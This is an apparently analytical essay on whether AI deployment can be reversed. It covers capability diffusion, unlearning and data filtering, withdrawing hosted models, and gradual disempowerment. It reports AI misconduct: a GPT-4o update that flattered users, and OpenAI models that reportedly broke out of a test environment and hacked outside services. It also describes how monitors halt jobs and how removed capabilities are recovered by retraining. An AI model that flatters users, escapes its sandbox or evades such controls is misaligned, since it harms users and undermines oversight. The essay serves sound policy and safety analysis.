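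MacKenzie finds the same effect in the history of the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until 1945. It then made its own bomb a top priority, partly because the American bombs had shown that one was feasible and partly because it felt threatened by the West. The Soviet programme could concentrate on plutonium at first, because the Americans had already shown that a plutonium bomb worked.

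AI has a recent parallel in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI presented its first, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how to train it. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Outsiders can't easily tell how much DeepSeek had already done before OpenAI's announcement. But after the paper came out, any competent developer could start from a method known to work.

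A rival can learn from a hosted model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer questions someone else's model and trains its own to imitate the answers. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* describes this as involving tens of thousands of questions. The two House committees write that major Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A host can close such accounts once it notices them, but the developer keeps the answers it has already collected.

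### How long a closed model stays ahead

The lag between open and closed models roughly shows how quickly capabilities spread by all these routes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

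Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and leading closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the point about private tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds an estimate for hacking skills from the British government's AI institute.

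| Estimate | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must have the higher score |
| How far behind are open models? | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| British AI institute, in Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

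Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks that the company had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65% of them, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model from April, and 85% for the best current closed model. Ergo was much further behind on a set of very long tasks, solving about 20% while the best closed model solved 73%.

These gaps also indicate how much time a company gains by withholding a dangerous model. The House chairmen report that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai. The developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Holding back Mythos Preview therefore seems to have given defenders about five months before anyone could download a similar model.

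A pause by the leading companies could gain more than five months, because open developers learn from the leaders' papers, products and model outputs. If the leaders stopped, the others would probably close most of the gap at their usual speed and then slow down, because they would have to find the next steps themselves.

### Whether a technology can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons can be lost. They argue that design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which exists only in people with practice, as well as on explicit knowledge, which people can write down. If design stopped and nobody trained new designers, they argue, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented. MacKenzie suggests that a break of two generations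 might be enough. A government that later wanted nuclear weapons would still have the documents, but it would have to relearn how to design them.

Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, which built the first bombs. In 1942, its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that the Soviets still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Lack of skill can't explain the whole delay, because some of that time was spent producing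 plutonium in a country devastated by war.

MacKenzie accepts three limits to the argument. People would still know that a bomb is possible, they could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and a crude weapon might need much less skill than the sophisticated ones states have built.

The argument hardly carries over to a finished AI model. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and copy by impersonal means, "such as in written documents or computer files". A model's weights are a computer file. The engineers who trained the model may have needed a great deal of tacit skill, but users can run it without any. Fuchs handed over a description of a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model gets the working product and can copy it. Bombs also deteriorate. Dennis notes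 in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that nuclear weapons need a costly support system just to maintain them, while a model needs only a backup drive and software that can still read the file.

The argument works better for the ability to train new frontier models. Published papers leave out much of what engineers learn about keeping thousands of chips working together, choosing data and noticing early that a training run is going wrong. After a halt of several years, many of these engineers would have left for other work, and after several decades much of their skill might be gone. Making the chips takes at least as much skill. Knowing how to train models is also of little use without chips, just as knowing how to build nuclear weapons is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) describes irreversible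 disarmament as the unmaking of a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. If governments agreed to, they could presumably dismantle frontier AI development in a similar way.

Even so, AI would be harder to uninvent than the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers in 1995, whereas a great many people have trained neural networks. Published models also preserve some of the practical skill needed to build AI. On FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, Amazon reports a score of 24.5 for Ergo, compared with 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 57.5 for the best closed model. Engineers restarting development after a long halt could get help from a saved open model, and the better the last published model was, the more it could help.

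Loss of skill both helps and hurts the case for a pause. A halt long enough for developers to lose their skills would make frontier development partly reversible, but the halt would also be hard to reverse because the people needed to resume the work would no longer know how.

### How much a permanent copy matters

A published model can remain available indefinitely, though hardly anyone would choose the original LLaMA today. But models can stay in use after better ones appear. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. If the better model is also open, it poses the same danger. Newer releases make an old one matter less, but they don't make it any easier to take the capability away from people who misuse it.

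Hardware is a more substantial obstacle. The largest open models don't run on a laptop, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes doubts about how easily companies can run Ergo themselves at first, since Amazon optimised it for its own chips. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for about two months, and a compressed version runs on four. A government might be able to track every cluster of 4,000 chips, but not every group of four. The hardware requirement also falls with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. Scarce hardware mostly limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once, which constrains a fraudster who wants to hold a million conversations but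 not someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen.

Defences can improve while a published model stays the same. Once developers fix a flaw and users install the update, the model can no longer exploit that flaw against them. Open models also help find and fix flaws. One of them, Large 4, scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching real bugs. But users remain exposed until they get the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. Biological defences are slower, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a browser.

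A ban on publishing would also sacrifice the benefits of openness. Users can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. Amazon says its customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and train them on their own data, and Mistral makes a similar case to organisations that have to keep data within their own borders. Some of these users benefit from the fact that nobody can recall the weights. The House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep using the Qwen models it already has, whereas a customer of a hosted Chinese service might suddenly lose access. A ban on future open releases would take this security away from law-abiding users, and would keep dangerous models out of circulation only if the other countries with capable developers joined in.

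## How far a capability can be removed from a trained model

Nobody can recall published weights, but that would matter less if developers could remove a model's dangerous skills before publishing it. Some removal techniques look successful when a user only asks the model questions, but in most tests a modest amount of further training brings the skills back. Leaving material that teaches those skills out of the training data works better, but developers have to decide to do that before training the model.

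### Why there is no record to delete

A neural network has no separate record of each fact that someone could find and delete, as an administrator can in a database. Each training example adjusts a large share of the weights, and the next example adjusts many of the same ones. What a model learns about viruses is therefore stored in the same weights as what it learns about cell biology and English grammar, and setting those weights to zero would damage all of it.

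Some techniques look for particular neurons, or patterns of activity, that carry the unwanted knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that these techniques assume the knowledge sits in a few identifiable places. It conjectures that existing methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the model's internal activity.

Developers can try to keep a model from using a piece of knowledge in four ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays, and people often reach it by rewording the request. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove the knowledge. Retraining starts again on data without the unwanted material and costs about as much as the original training. Filtering removes the material before the first training run, so the developer pays for only one.

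*Position* (2026), a paper on terminology, proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for methods whose result roughly matches retraining without the data. By that standard, a properly unlearned model must also lose anything useful it learned from the unwanted material. Most of what developers call unlearning tries to avoid that loss.

### How one unlearning method works

Many later studies use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, as the one to beat. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other texts. When a model reads a passage, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and hands this to the next layer. RMU takes certain layers and picks a random list of numbers, v. It then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

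L = average over the forget set of ‖h(x) − v‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the current model's representation of passage x, h₀(x) is the original model's, and the double bars denote distance. The first term shrinks as the representations of passages on the unwanted subject approach the same noise. The second stays small as long as the representations of other passages stay close to the originals. The developer chooses α, the weight given to preserving those other representations.

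A simpler method, gradient difference, works on the model's predictions instead. It minimises −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set), so the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at everything else.

Neither formula requires the knowledge to disappear. A model can satisfy RMU's formula by detecting the subject and garbling it from that point on, while the weights that encode the facts stay mostly unchanged. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that further training easily reverses unlearning because of this kind of shortcut, which it calls "spurious suppressors". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between suppressing behaviour, weakening knowledge and truly deleting it, and classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

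### Hidden or removed

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), an influential early test, starts from a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning, U(θ), carry no information about the answer, Y. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, if a model has really forgotten that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its weights should look no different, chance aside, from those of a model that had originally learned 1949.

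Nobody can check directly whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly on Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retaught the model four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retaught facts gave no clues to the others, any recovery had to come from knowledge still in the weights. With each of three unlearning methods, the model's accuracy on the remaining facts was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. In one experiment, they strengthened one of the methods, RMU, until accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and the model still recovered the "forgotten" years.

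The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four answers already earns 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still be in place.

Unlearning did better on the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, close to the result for a model that had never seen the birthdays. Tests that plant a fact and then remove it can therefore make unlearning look better than it is. The recovery test works only for separate facts, not for a skill like programming, where learning one part helps with the others.

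Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs don't reliably indicate whether a capability has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text. No method that works on outputs could do better. But when both models were trained further on Korean, the bilingual one regained the language much faster than the English-only one learned it. A new network trained from scratch to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

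This suggested applying unlearning and then distilling the result into a blank network, which learns the model's answers without inheriting traces of the removed capability in its weights. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computing power, which damages the unlearned model with random noise and repairs it by imitation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing power to produce. Results were weaker on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, where the method slowed relearning but lowered performance on a test of general knowledge by about 5%. The researchers suspect that they cut the repair phase too short. If the 60–80% figure held for frontier models, thorough removal would take most of the computing power of another training run, and the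 result would arguably be a new model.

### Leaving the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might relate to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier late in training to restore flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

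The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but on threat-related questions they did no better than chance in the harder of two formats. When the researchers then trained them on the withheld subject, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The best rival safeguard failed even after training on unrelated text, which did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the withheld subject.

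O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, since it is less than a thousandth of the models' training data. They expect data quality to be a bigger obstacle than quantity, and note that the fairly harmless research materials they relied on cost over $200,000 to produce.

Their models were also weak by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is some way short of an ability to cause harm. Even as a test of facts, the standard benchmark is easy to game: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they built stricter versions. And a filtered model can still use what someone shows it. Given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well, so a search tool could hand back much of what the filter took out. (A user with such a tool could also have found the passage without the model.)

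### How long filtering lasts

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about a 30th. These figures measure performance on release, and a model that performs very poorly then may still learn the subject quickly.

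Two other studies measured how much further training a model needs to match one trained on all the data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of the weights for the unwanted subject during training and set them to zero afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also interrupted training at regular intervals to raise the model's error on some of the removed documents. The table gives the number of tokens needed in each case.

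| Safeguard | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, about 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Reserving weights, then deleting them | 92 million | not tested |
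| Suppression during training | not tested | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi's method multiplies the training needed to restore a removed capability by 20, but from a small base, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's training data. Every safeguard they tried failed within the training budget they allowed.

The two columns differ by a factor of several hundred for document filtering, probably in part because the studies measured recovery differently. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so a filtered model had to make up for all the biology articles it had missed. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned its medicine from educational web pages, but their test used medical research papers. A model can catch up on that test partly by learning how such papers are written, so Glarou and Jaggi's figures may understate how long the medical knowledge itself takes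 to return.

A study of specialised biological models is less open to that doubt. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Further training on the withheld sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. In this field most of the relevant data is public, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues rely on is largely missing. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

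Restoring a protein model 20 times as large took at least 30 times as much effort, so for much larger models the effort could become a real barrier to recovery. Rathi and Radford's results are less encouraging, because their larger models needed a smaller share of the original training effort to recover. None of these studies tested a model anywhere near the frontier.

### Mistakes in the filter

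Filtering training data removes only the harmful documents that the filter detects. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer who wants to keep more of the harmless documents has to let more hazardous ones through. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

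Reserving weights for a capability helps even when some of the relevant documents go unlabelled. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, what the model learned from those documents still tended to collect in the reserved weights, so deleting those weights removed it too. The method slowed learning of everything else by about 6%.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use a related design with a removable module for each sensitive subject. They trained a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module reduced the model's knowledge of that subject about as much as filtering the training data would have, and one training run replaced five. The result held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues expect that a determined adversary could recover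 part of a removed skill. A developer could keep the complete model on its own computers for vetted users and publish a version without the modules. Removing a module is close to deleting a record from a database, but it works only for subjects the developer chose before training.

### Working out what was left out

Even if a filter removes every document it targets, a capable model may infer some of what they contained. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) describes out-of-context reasoning, in which a model deduces things beyond the facts it was taught. For example, a model that learns where Raul lives may correctly say that he speaks French, though no training text says so. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a 2024 experiment in which models worked out a concept from many examples, none of which was enough on its own to identify it. In *Out-of-Context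 Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about invented chatbots to infer which of them had produced sample replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve, though two models are weak evidence.

The protein study is somewhat reassuring, because models that had not seen a family of viruses mostly failed to learn the missing skill from other families. But when Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on a prediction task, using only non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original shortfall on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead.

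A protein model with 3 billion parameters can't reason through a textbook, but a frontier model that knows the surrounding science and can do original research could presumably rediscover some of what was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved questions. The harder the missing step is for a human expert, the more protection filtering probably still gives.

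### Prevention and repair

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* correctly says that users can't reactivate a capability that a model never learned, but they can teach it to the model, and the recovery figures show that some models need little teaching. Filtering lowers the chance that a deployment is bad, but it doesn't change q, the chance of undoing a bad deployment in the worked example. It also works only for dangers that the developer foresaw. If researchers discover next year that it is dangerous for models to know some ordinary-looking body of chemistry, every model that has already learned it will still have it.

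The developer of a hosted model can still act on that discovery. It can block requests on the subject within days, apply unlearning as a stopgap, and train a replacement without the material. Weak unlearning is more useful here because outsiders can't retrain the model to undo it unless the host sells that service. Cleverly worded prompts may still get around it. The developer can also filter a subject out of the training data and let vetted users look it up through a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A thorough repair takes most of a training run and gives customers a somewhat different model from the one they built on.

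If a model's weights are already public, removing a capability does not change the copies people have downloaded, and the people most likely to misuse the old version have the least reason to replace it.

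## Withdrawing hosted models that people and firms depend on

The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, which makes hosting the most reversible way to release a model. But people soon start to depend on the model, and withdrawing it then causes more disruption, even though it is technically as easy as before.

When someone sends a message to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, the company's computers receive it along with the name of a model. They look up which weights that name currently refers to and use them to compute the answer. The company can undo an update by pointing the name back to the older weights, as long as it has kept them. It can also stop offering the model by rejecting requests for that name.

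A developer can also limit how many people a faulty model reaches. Before a full launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and studies their ratings and usage. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. If a trial goes badly, ending it causes little disruption because few people depend on the model yet.

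### The rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rolled back a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal monitoring had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

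The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took roughly three of them to conclude that something was wrong. Noticing the problem sooner would have helped more than switching versions faster.

OpenAI could have noticed the fault before the launch. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. The update also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would have scored well. In the worked example, a small trial did nearly as well as a perfect pause because it revealed as much as full deployment. OpenAI's trial involved real users but missed the fault because it didn't measure flattery.

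### Stopping a program and undoing its work

OpenAI can now stop some of its models much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's system stops a job. Monitoring models check what the models in training are doing and can flag or pause a job. To stop one, the monitoring software sends the job's identification number to the central system. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions. If the central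 system fails or someone tampers with it, all such requests fail until it is working again.

The 35-second figure applies to research jobs such as training and testing, not to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and that it can already take models on those services offline. The figure also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem.

Halting a program prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. A job that sends ten commands a second to outside computers could send another 350 in the 35 seconds after an order to stop. If an AI agent has deleted a customer's files, the customer needs a backup to restore them, and if it has paid the wrong supplier, the supplier has to return the money. Developers can prepare for such mistakes by making agents work on copies, keep logs and wait for approval before steps that affect outsiders, though this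 makes the agents slower and less useful.

Damage to other organisations' systems is harder to repair because the developer doesn't control those systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Stopping the models could not restore those systems. Likewise, the April rollback changed ChatGPT's later answers but could not undo the consequences for anyone who had already acted rashly with the model's encouragement.

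### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months. It restored the model for paying subscribers after users objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to please.

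OpenAI prepared the second removal more carefully. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. The company said it had improved the personality and creative abilities of its newer models in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The group was probably larger than that percentage suggests. If the percentage is of 500 million users, the figure from April 2025, the group was half a million people. If the user base includes people with free accounts, who did not regain GPT-4o in August, the share was higher among people who had the choice.

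Business, enterprise and education customers had longer to adapt. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that they could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. The company moved existing conversations to newer models. The withdrawal was only partial, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model.

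In each of these episodes, users could switch to another model of similar or greater ability. A government that considered all models above a certain level of ability dangerous would have to withdraw the replacements too. OpenAI expected the loss of GPT-4o to frustrate some users even though they had replacements, so people would probably resist much more strongly if a withdrawal left them with nothing comparable.

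### How reliance raises the cost

Firms that build procedures around a particular model write instructions that work well with it, learn which mistakes to check for and connect it to their own software. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, customers whose workflows rely on an older model can keep using it for a limited period. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Patel (2026) asked whether a smaller model would disappear from Microsoft's cloud service on 31 March, and needed to switch before the live product failed. One forum post isn't enough to establish how common this problem is. But Patel had about six weeks to find a replacement, while an emergency withdrawal might give customers no warning.

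Contracts and investment add to the cost of withdrawing a model. A firm that has promised customers round-the-clock support may owe them compensation if the model that provides it is withdrawn, and a firm that borrowed to build a product on the model still has to repay the loan. Firms could limit these losses by keeping a second supplier or some trained staff in reserve, but that costs money every year and looks wasteful while the model remains available.

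Lost skills can take longer to replace than software. Suppose a company lets its translators go after a model takes over their work. If the model were withdrawn a month later, the company could probably rehire most of them. After five years, some would have retired or changed careers, and the company would have trained no replacements.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that skills can start to disappear before AI takes over the work, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". If firms and workers expect machines to do a job soon, they have less reason to invest in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely. They don't measure this effect, but the reasoning is plausible for any job that takes years to learn.

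Withdrawing a hosted model can also hurt users who are emotionally attached to it. The host can help a firm by giving it more notice or paying for its move to another model, but a user who misses the old model's manner may not want a replacement, even a better one.

In the worked example, q, the chance that people can undo a bad deployment, was fixed. For a hosted model, q starts close to 1 for harms that end when the host switches the model off. It falls as more people depend on the model, because the host becomes less willing to switch it off. If a good substitute appears, q can rise again, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o between August 2025 and February 2026.

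### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could become irreversibly dependent on AI. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue.

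Dependence on AI can grow without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster and more cheaply. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals. As more work and social life run through AI, people who avoid it find it harder to take part in either. Each company can still cancel its AI service, but if it does so alone, it falls behind and the wider economy hardly changes.

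A government could order everyone to stop together, but by then it might rely on tax revenue from AI, and AI companies could use their wealth to lobby against the order. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence without any single decision to give it up.

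Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret events, form movements and come into conflict, so society's path may branch or reverse. Jedlička says the scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that economic, cultural and political pressures would make resistance hard, but offer little evidence that it would fail.

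The return of GPT-4o gives each side some support. Users got a large company to reverse its decision within a month, which is the kind of collective action Jedlička expects, but they did so to keep an AI model in service. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes attachment and lock-in, so it allows for lasting dependence as well as revolt.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. If AI systems are aligned (they reliably do what people want), they might handle complex problems better than people do and even increase people's effective control. The post also suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, but might recognize the danger of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup too late. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration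 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

To respond in time, people would have to notice the problem while withdrawal is still feasible. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think that growth might hide it, because people could stay well off through share ownership, government payments or a basic income while losing their say in how the economy develops. To make the change visible, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, which seems fair. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how fast dependence grows or how much would be too much to reverse.

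### Relying on a restriction

People can come to depend on a restriction as well. If a government banned AI translation, translators would keep their jobs, students would train for the profession, and agencies would sign contracts expecting the ban to last. Ending the ban five years later would hurt these people, just as shutting down a translation model would hurt firms that had replaced their translators with it. Each group would have a reason to resist the change that hurt it.

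Adjusting to the loss of a model could still take longer than adopting one after a ban. If a good translation model existed when a ban on using it ended, agencies could start using it within weeks, while a firm that lost its model and had no substitute might need years to rebuild a staff of translators. A ban on developing such models would remove much of that difference, because someone would have to build one after the ban ended.

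## Why interest groups and institutions keep restrictions in place

Translators who depended on a ban would want to keep it, but they wouldn't necessarily succeed. Economists who work on public choice theory, a field that took shape in the 1960s, try to predict which groups get the policies they want. They assume that voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists respond to incentives much as buyers and sellers do. Officials may care about the public, but they also care about their careers, their budgets and who gets the blame.

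Most of the theory's mechanisms help keep existing rules in place, which supports the fear that an AI pause would become permanent. But one of the best-known mechanisms, applied to AI companies, suggests that a pause would end too early.

### Concentrated benefits and dispersed costs

Small groups with a lot to gain tend to organise, while large groups whose members each lose a little mostly don't. Mancur Olson set out the reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a city issues 1,000 taxi licences and refuses to issue more. Fares rise, so a million passengers each pay an extra $60 a year and each licence brings in an extra $60,000. A passenger who campaigns against the limit can save only $60 a year, and would save just as much by staying at home while others campaigned. Each licence holder has $60,000 a year at stake, and there are few enough of them to notice who isn't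 helping.

George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971. As McDonnell explains in *What caused airline deregulation*, Stigler argued that regulated firms capture the agency that oversees them, which then keeps out competitors or keeps prices high. Sam Peltzman formalised the theory in 1976 and showed that firms don't usually get everything they want. In his 1989 review, *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman explains that politicians look after their own interests, so groups can win them over with money or other support.

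Firms that want protection seldom have to argue for it alone. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, because they shut down the legal competition. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule for everyone is easy to enforce and leaves them few chances to make a mistake.

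An AI pause could attract a similar coalition. The Baptists would be campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers might be firms that earn fees from inspecting data centres. A fixed limit on the size of training runs is also the kind of simple rule that Yandle expects regulators to like, and they might keep it after better algorithms had made the number meaningless. The campaigners could still be right about the danger, but it would be harder to find out when the danger had passed, because some of the best-informed people would then lose their income.

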